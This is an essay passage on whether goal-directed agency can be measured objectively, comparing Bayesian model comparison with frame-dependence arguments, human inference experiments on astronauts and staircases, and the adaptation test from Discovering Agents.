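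The choice of language has less effect on whether a goal counts as a real pattern than on whether the goal is a better explanation than a rule. If a goal saves one bit per move over the move-by-move list, the saving eventually exceeds the constant that a change of language can add, and all observers will agree that the pattern exists. But the goal's lead over a rule may not grow at all, as with the balloon and "keep going" in the corridor, so observers with different languages can disagree about which is better no matter how many moves they see.

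*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) similarly argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but that how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer is an objective fact. Rohin Shah's summary of the essay mentions superintelligent Martians who could predict every human move from physics and might not see humans as agents. In a Bayesian comparison, the Martians' device models would already predict human behavior almost perfectly, so adding goals would improve the predictions little, if at all. By Dennett's test, human goals would still be real patterns, even though the Martians had no use for them.

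The philosopher Christian List takes a more strongly realist view in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition, just as a driving license is evidence that somebody can drive. If predictive success defined agency, the rolling ball would be an agent for any observer who had no better rule for it. On List's view, that observer is mistaken, and the posterior of 0.98 after thirty steps was misleading evidence. This seems closer to how most people would put it, but it requires a separate account of what agency is. List's account refers to states that represent how things are and how they should be, and a trajectory alone can't establish that a system has such states.

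### Which arguments for relativity apply

Several authors go further than Dennett and argue that every measure of agency depends on the observer's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. An observer can't check any of these without a prior commitment, and together the commitments make up a *reference frame*. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

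Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries applies before the Bayesian comparison starts, since Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may or may not count as part of the person. A comment under jbkjr's essay describes a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet controls it. Suppose somebody uses a hidden magnet to pull the ball through a maze to the red balloon in 40 moves, without a mistake and with only one best action at each step. Device models that react to the cell ahead can't predict the turns, so the agent explanation is more probable. Now suppose the observer also records the direction of the magnet as an input, and gives half the device prior to the rule "move toward the magnet", with an unknown error rate. This rule contributes 1/2 × 1/41 to the device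 mixture, and the red balloon contributes 1/4 × 1/41 to the agent mixture, so the probability of "agent" falls to about one third.

The ball moved in the same way both times. No hypothesis has to predict the inputs, so once the magnet is an input, the observer no longer has to explain its movement, which was the part of the behavior that required a goal. An observer who draws the boundary around the ball, the magnet and the hand that moves it has to explain that movement again. The example also covers the second condition. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.

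On goals, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and so could have that as its goal. An observer needs some principle to decide whether this is a meaningful goal. Orseau and colleagues need one too, and theirs is a weighted list of goals. But they write the list down, so a critic can change it and repeat the calculation. The fourth condition doesn't apply, because a system can have a high posterior without ever adapting.

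A quantity that depends on a reference frame need not be subjective. Velocity depends on one, and physicists measure it without difficulty. They also have formulas for converting a velocity from one frame to another, but results of the Bayesian comparison can't always be converted this way. Observers who disagree only about the prior odds can convert each other's results by multiplication, but those who disagree about the list of goals have to redo the comparison from the trajectory. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing frames. It could at least rule some out, such as a pair of classes that both predict worse than random guessing, but anyone who picks the frame after seeing the data can still include goals tailored to that data.

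Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their arguments aim mainly at other measures, and only some apply to the Bayesian comparison. In one argument, a mouse wants cheese but the maze has none, so every route is equally good and random wandering counts as optimal. This is a problem for a measure based only on whether behavior is optimal. In the Bayesian comparison, a goal that favors no action predicts behavior no better than random guessing, so the agent explanation gains no support from it.

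Another argument involves two mice that compete for the same piece of cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The agent mixture can't predict anything until the observer has worked out the best actions. This makes the posterior harder to compute, but it doesn't show that the posterior lacks a definite value.

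Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That result counts against inferring a system's goals from its internals, but Bayesian model comparison infers them from behavior. They also warn that anyone who probes for intentional behavior will find it. This is a fair description of inverse reinforcement learning, but model comparison includes a class of devices, so it can favor a device explanation, as it did for the circles.

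Their point about granularity does apply to the comparison. Their general conclusion about the fit between model and system also accurately describes what the posterior measures once the observer has stated the priors.

### Astronauts, rolling balls and dancers

People often make such judgments, as when a hiker finds a stack of rocks in the woods and concludes that somebody was there. Kwon, McBean and colleagues have built a computational model of these inferences. In several experiments, participants know that exactly one of two causes was at work, so the probability of "agent" is literally the probability that an agent was the cause.

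Meng, Griffiths and Xu (2017), in *Inferring Intentional Agents From Violation of Randomness*, asked 40 people to imagine searching deep space for lost astronauts. A receiver picks up eight radio waves in a row, each one of two types. The participants judged whether each of the 256 possible sequences came from an astronaut or from a natural phenomenon that produces both types equally often. Another 34 people judged whether the same sequences came from a random process, such as a coin toss, or a nonrandom one. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.84. The less random a sequence looked, the more often people attributed it to an astronaut.

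Meng and colleagues model both judgments with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, P(sequence | random) / P(sequence | regular). A random process gives every sequence a probability of 1/256. The regular process repeats one of 22 motifs, each one to four symbols long, and sometimes switches to another. They fitted two parameters, one for staying with a motif and one for preferring short motifs, and the fitted model correlated at 0.72 with the judgments about astronauts and 0.75 with those about randomness.

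In a second experiment, 105 people played the lost astronaut and composed a signal. Forty sent the same wave eight times, a good choice, since 76% of the earlier judgments had attributed such a signal to a human. Twenty alternated between the two waves, which would have worked poorly because only 40% of the judgments had attributed such sequences to a human, slightly below the average of 43% for all sequences.

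Monotonous repetition indicates a device on the grid but is the best sign of a person in the astronaut story, because the participants were comparing an agent with chance rather than with a device. Nature in the story behaves like a fair coin, so any regularity favors the astronaut. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness also compares an agent with chance.

Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, added the device. Sixty people watched a video of a staircase whose steps each play a note. A curtain then hid the staircase, five notes sounded, and the participants judged whether a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred had come down behind it, on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to 2 (definitely Fred). On one staircase the notes descended from top to bottom, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other they were out of order. The table gives the average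 answers.

| Notes heard | Staircase with descending notes | Staircase with scrambled notes |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The descending scale is equally orderly on both staircases, but people attributed it to Fred only where a ball could not have produced it. They even preferred Fred as the source of disorderly notes when a ball would have played a scale. Schachner and Kim tested only the direction of these effects and did not calculate probabilities. Bayes' rule predicts this direction, since a device that predicts the notes well reduces support for the agent explanation. The rule "keep going" likewise reduced support for an agent explanation of the rolling ball on the grid.

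People also attribute some goals that seem made to fit the behavior. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that when intentional actions have no external effect, as in dance, adults infer that the movements themselves are the goal. So "it wants to go in circles" may be a natural explanation for someone who already thinks the circling triangle is an agent. It is a separate question whether people would also count that goal as evidence that the triangle is an agent.

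None of these studies tested the 2018 model itself, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The staircase design would suit such a test. Participants could learn that either a ball or a character is moving through the corridor, then rate a straight run and a run around a bend. People who know how balls roll would presumably rate ten straight steps much lower than the formula's 0.87.

### When somebody moves the balloon

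Dennett describes each of the dotted pictures as a window on a much larger world of data. A trajectory is also such a window, and a pattern inside it may not continue outside. Shah raises this problem in a comment on jbkjr's essay. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts a system, observers still need a reason to expect it to succeed in circumstances they haven't observed. Shah is concerned with arguments about AI risk, which depend on how a system will act in situations that have never occurred. Shah thinks these arguments need further support, for example from the system's mechanism or the biases of its training.

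The rolling ball example shows that extrapolation can fail badly. After the ball has taken ten steps toward the balloon, somebody moves the balloon to a cell behind the ball. An observer with the 2018 hypothesis classes gives "agent" a probability of 87%, and therefore gives an 80% probability that the ball will turn around. The ball keeps rolling forward, and that single step lowers the probability of "agent" to 19%. The observer learns quickly, but only after making a confident, wrong prediction in the first new situation.

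Adding the right device removes the false confidence but doesn't settle the question. Suppose an observer again watches a triangle and considers only three explanations: it wants the red balloon, it wants to reach the right-hand end of the corridor, or it is a device that keeps moving in the same direction. The two goals have a prior of 1/4 each, and the device has a prior of 1/2. Each explanation has one unknown error rate, so all three give the ten steps to the right a probability of 1/11, and the posteriors equal the priors. When the balloon moves behind the triangle, the first explanation predicts a step to the left with probability 11/12, and the other two predict a step to the right with the same probability.

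| Explanation | Before the move | After a step to the left | After a step to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the red balloon | 25% | 92% | 1% |
| Wants to reach the right-hand end | 25% | 3% | 33% |
| Keeps going | 50% | 6% | 66% |

If the triangle steps left, the probability that it is an agent is 94%. If it steps right, the probability is still 34%, because a triangle that wants to reach the end of the corridor has no reason to care about the balloon. Separating that goal from the rule would take a different change, such as a wall across the corridor with a way around it. In an essay in *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019), Jon Bowen considers such flexibility in reaching a goal the distinctive mark of goal-directed behavior. For example, a person who wants to get below the ground can fetch a shovel, but a dropped object stops when it lands.

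Until the balloon moved, the observer's prediction for the new situation depended entirely on the priors. In reply to Shah, jbkjr suggests requiring an intentional model to stay accurate in new situations, and accepts that this needs further assumptions about how the system works internally. Shah agrees. In a Bayesian comparison, such assumptions can enter through the priors, as knowledge about balls did with the rule "keep going".

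### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, so choosing right leads to the cheese 70% of the time. If slipperier ice made the mouse slide the wrong way three times out of four, choosing left would be better, and a mouse that knew this would switch.

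To run the test, an experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese for a series of trials, gives the mouse time to learn, and checks whether its settled behavior has changed. A further step identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chances of getting the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect, so getting the cheese is its goal.

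Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the 2018 definition, which they interpret as saying that a goal compresses an agent's behavior. The first is that a system with very few possible behaviors leaves nothing to compress. For the mouse, the 2018 formulas bear this out exactly. Suppose it goes right R times and left L times, always from the middle square. With two actions and one context, the device mixture gives this record the probability

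R! L! / (R + L + 1)!.

The goal of reaching the right-hand square gives the record the same probability, with steps to the left counted as mistakes, and so does the goal of reaching the left-hand square. The two mixtures therefore give every possible record the same probability, so the posterior would stay at one half even if the mouse went right a thousand times in a row.

The second objection is that the definition depends only on what a system actually does. An observer may classify a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, even though the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

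An observer can at least partly meet both objections by recording what happens when conditions change. Suppose the cheese is on the right for ten trials and on the left for ten, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. If the candidate goals are to find the cheese and to avoid it, the agent mixture gives this record a probability of 1/21. Devices that can't detect the cheese give it about 1 in 3.9 million, so the odds for "agent" are about 185,000 to 1. The observer can use the adaptation test to decide which data to collect and the Bayesian comparison to weigh them.

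The odds shrink to about 6 to 1 if the devices can smell which side the cheese is on. A mouse with the fixed rule "follow the smell" changes sides as reliably as one that plans. Kenton and colleagues count only a change in the rule itself as adaptation, not an action that varies with what the mouse senses on a particular trial. But this distinction is hard to draw. Abel and colleagues point out that the same policy can count as adaptive, because its outputs vary with its inputs, or as fixed, because it always responds to the same input in the same way. A commenter on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that nothing clearly separates the variables that describe a situation from those that describe a mechanism. The summary includes the caveat that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables, so the test is relative to a frame as well.

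It also classifies some familiar cases differently. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a policy that a program has learned by trial and error. Training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes. AlphaGo's policy network is not an agent on its own by this standard. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play for more. "It wants to win" would still be the best short description of its play under the old rules, but would predict the wrong moves under the new ones.
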